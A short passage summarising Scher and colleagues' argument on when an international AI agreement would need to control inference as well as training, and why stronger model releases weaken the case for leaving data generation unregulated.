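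Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control inference as well as training once existing models can cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research just by running. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive and much harder to verify, and they judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to require them. The case for leaving data generation unregulated therefore weakens as developers release stronger models before an agreement begins.
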